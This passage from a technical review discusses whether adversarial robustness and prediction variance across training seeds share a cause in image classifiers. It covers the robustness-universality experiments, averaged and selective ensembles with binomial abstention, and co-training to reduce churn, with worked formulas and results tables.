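Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks trained for the same task become highly similar, regardless of their design or initial weights. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested this by comparing pairs of networks with different designs, trained with $L_2$ budgets of up to 3 on ImageNet and up to 1 on CIFAR-10.

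As the training budget rose, the networks agreed less often on ordinary images. Robust networks are usually less accurate, which could explain some of this, but agreement was also much lower than their accuracies would have allowed. Because of the differences in design, this result doesn't measure variance between seeds, but it does show that robustness doesn't force networks towards the same predictions.

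On ImageNet, different networks' representations just before the last layer grew more similar as robustness increased, according to four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four showed a significant trend.

Klabunde and colleagues also made images that kept only the features a particular network used. They started with a picture from another class and altered it until the network represented it almost as it did the target picture. Robust networks agreed more often on these images than ordinary networks did. One reason may be that tiny changes were enough for an ordinary network, so the image still looked like the starting picture and contained little that a second network would recognize as the target. Images made with robust networks visibly contained parts of the target.

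If the representations are similar, the disagreement on ordinary images may come from the last layer. To test this, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the last layer of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one and trained only that layer. The resulting networks agreed with each other more than the original robust networks or ordinary networks did, except in some pairs that included a weak 18-layer ResNet. This is expected if much of the disagreement comes from training the last layer together with the rest of the network. Training a linear layer on fixed features is a convex problem, and in Summers and Dinneen's experiments a one-bit change changed none of a linear classifier's predictions.

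The new last layers also made the networks less accurate. They increased agreement between networks but made the networks somewhat less robust to attack, which is hard to explain if instability and fragility always have the same cause.

### Averaging over runs

We can also ask whether making predictions more repeatable makes a network harder to attack. The simplest way to make them repeatable is to remove the randomness from training. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues did this for a 32-layer ResNet on ordinary processors, churn fell from 8.0% to exactly zero and accuracy hardly changed. But this only reproduces one particular network, and gives no reason to expect that network to be harder to attack than any other.

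A more informative intervention is to make predictions more similar across seeds. Averaging the logits of $K$ independent networks does this by reducing the spread of the margin from σ to $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ while leaving its mean at μ. The attack distance also grows, because the networks' gradients only partly agree. If the gradients of any two networks have a cosine of $c$, the distance grows by the same factor as for an attack that must flip every network's label. That factor is about 1.9 for ten networks with c = 0.2. For an input with μ = 2, σ = 2 and g = 10, averaging ten such networks lowers the chance of error from 15.9% to about 0.08% but raises the attack distance only from 0.2 to 0.38. Adding more networks can make the average as repeatable as we like, but it can't remove the part of the slope that the networks share. This fits the results of attacks on randomized ensembles, where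 using networks with different seeds gave little extra protection.

### Ensembles that can abstain

However many networks an ensemble contains, a few inputs will split its vote almost evenly, and a new set of seeds could reverse the result. Black and colleagues designed selective ensembles to abstain on these inputs. Suppose the most popular label gets $n_A$ votes and the runner-up gets $n_B$. The ensemble runs a two-sided binomial test of whether the votes could have come from a fair coin:

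$$p = \min\left\{1,\; 2 \sum_{k=n_A}^{n_A+n_B} \binom{n_A+n_B}{k}\, 2^{-(n_A+n_B)}\right\}$$

The ensemble gives the most popular label if $p$ is at most α, set at 0.05, and otherwise abstains. With ten networks, it answers on a 9–1 vote (p = 0.021) but abstains on an 8–2 vote (p = 0.109). An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote gives p = 0.0625. With twenty networks, a 15–5 vote is enough for an answer.

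The test guarantees that, for any input, there is at most an α probability that the ensemble gives a label other than the one most runs would choose. Black and colleagues tested it on seven datasets, using networks that differed only in their random initial weights.

| Dataset | Accuracy of one network | Inputs with any disagreement between single networks | Abstention, 10 networks | Abstention, 20 networks |
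|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 73.0% | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Adult (census) | 84.2% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Seizure | 97.3% | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Warfarin dosing | 68.6% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 82.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 6.1% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Colon tissue | 92.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

Selective ensembles of ten networks never gave contradictory labels on any test input, but contradictions would be rare even if each network chose between two labels by tossing a coin. Two such ensembles would give opposite answers only about once in 4,300 comparisons, because both would need a lopsided vote, in opposite directions.

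The seed can still determine whether a person gets an answer. If 80% of runs give an applicant the same label, an ensemble of ten answers about 38% of the time, so about 47% of the time one of two such ensembles will answer and the other will abstain. The zero in the experiments presumably excludes these cases. Abstaining can also leave many applicants without an answer. On German Credit, ensembles of ten were right about 81% of the time when they answered, but they gave the right answer for only 57.6% of all applicants.

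The main experiments didn't test selective ensembles against attacks. Their voting rule comes from randomized smoothing, where the votes are one network's predictions for noisy copies of an input. There, a clear majority can guarantee that small perturbations won't change the label. In a selective ensemble, the votes are predictions for the same input by networks from different training runs, so the guarantee covers retraining but not perturbations.

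Averaging may even help an attacker who has only an older version of the model. Black and colleagues compared the input gradients of networks with different seeds. On German Credit, two networks typically shared just over one of their five most influential features. The gradients became more similar when they averaged over more networks. In the linear approximation, the gradients of two separately trained ensembles have a cosine of

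$$\frac{K c}{1+(K-1)\,c}$$

With c = 0.2 and ten networks in each ensemble, this is 0.71. An attack that barely fools one ensemble would have to be about 1.4 times as long to fool the other, compared with five times as long for two single networks. Retraining an ensemble would therefore protect it less from old attacks than retraining a single network would.

### Penalising disagreement during training

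An ensemble is expensive to run because every input has to pass through every network. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduced churn with a method that leaves only one network to run. They trained two networks together and penalised differences between their predicted probabilities:

$$L(w_1) + L(w_2) + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{SKL}\big(f(x_i; w_1),\, f(x_i; w_2)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two networks' weights, and SKL is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The constant β sets the penalty's strength. After training, they kept one network from each pair and measured churn between networks from separate pairs.

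They also tried penalising the entropy of the predictions, which is meant to widen the gap between the probabilities of each network's top two classes. Two networks can only disagree on an input if their probabilities differ by more than the smaller of their two gaps. Co-training is meant to reduce that difference.

| Dataset | Churn, ordinary training | Entropy penalty | Co-training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
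| CIFAR-10 | 5.72% | 5.59% | 4.29% | 4.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.77% | 26.55% | 17.70% | 17.09% |
| ImageNet | 15.22% | 14.92% | 11.45% | 11.05% |

Co-training reduced churn by 25–34%. It also improved accuracy, but by too little to explain the whole reduction. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 24.0% to 23.3%. Co-training uses twice as much computation as training a single network. Training an ensemble of two networks and then training a third to imitate the ensemble uses three times as much as a single network, and it reduced churn by less.

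Bhojanapalli and colleagues report accuracy, churn and calibration in their main results, but not resistance to attack. The entropy penalty barely changed churn, and a similar penalty used by Cubuk and colleagues made their networks no harder to fool with black-box attacks. Both results make sense if the penalty mostly inflates the logits.

Co-trained networks would be more interesting to attack because co-training made the ImageNet predictions less confident but more repeatable. This must be because the differences between runs shrank, not because the gaps grew. If those differences come from random ripples that also make the function steep, co-training should increase attack distances. But the penalty applies only to training inputs, so the networks may remain just as steep in directions in which the data never vary.

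### What the interventions say about a common cause

Two sets of experiments are evidence against the idea that instability and fragility have only one cause. Yu and colleagues found that training with small perturbation budgets made networks more robust but made their clean predictions vary more. Klabunde and colleagues found that giving networks new last layers made them agree more with each other but resist attacks less. Neither group varied only the seed, so these results don't rule out a single cause for fragility and the variance that comes from the seed alone.

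Prediction variance and adversarial fragility still plausibly share part of their cause. Extra data made networks both steadier and more robust, which is expected if it increased the margin relative to both the spread and the slope. Adversarial training could lower the margin and still increase attack distance if it lowered the slope proportionally more. The methods designed for repeatability can't show whether the cause is shared until someone also attacks the resulting networks.

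A more direct test would be to train networks on the same data at several perturbation budgets, with many seeds at each, and measure μ, σ and g for every test input. If σ fell in proportion to g as the budget grew, even among inputs with similar margins, that would be good evidence that the same irregularities cause both instability and fragility. If g fell while σ stayed the same, adversarial training would be removing a source of fragility that has little to do with differences between runs.
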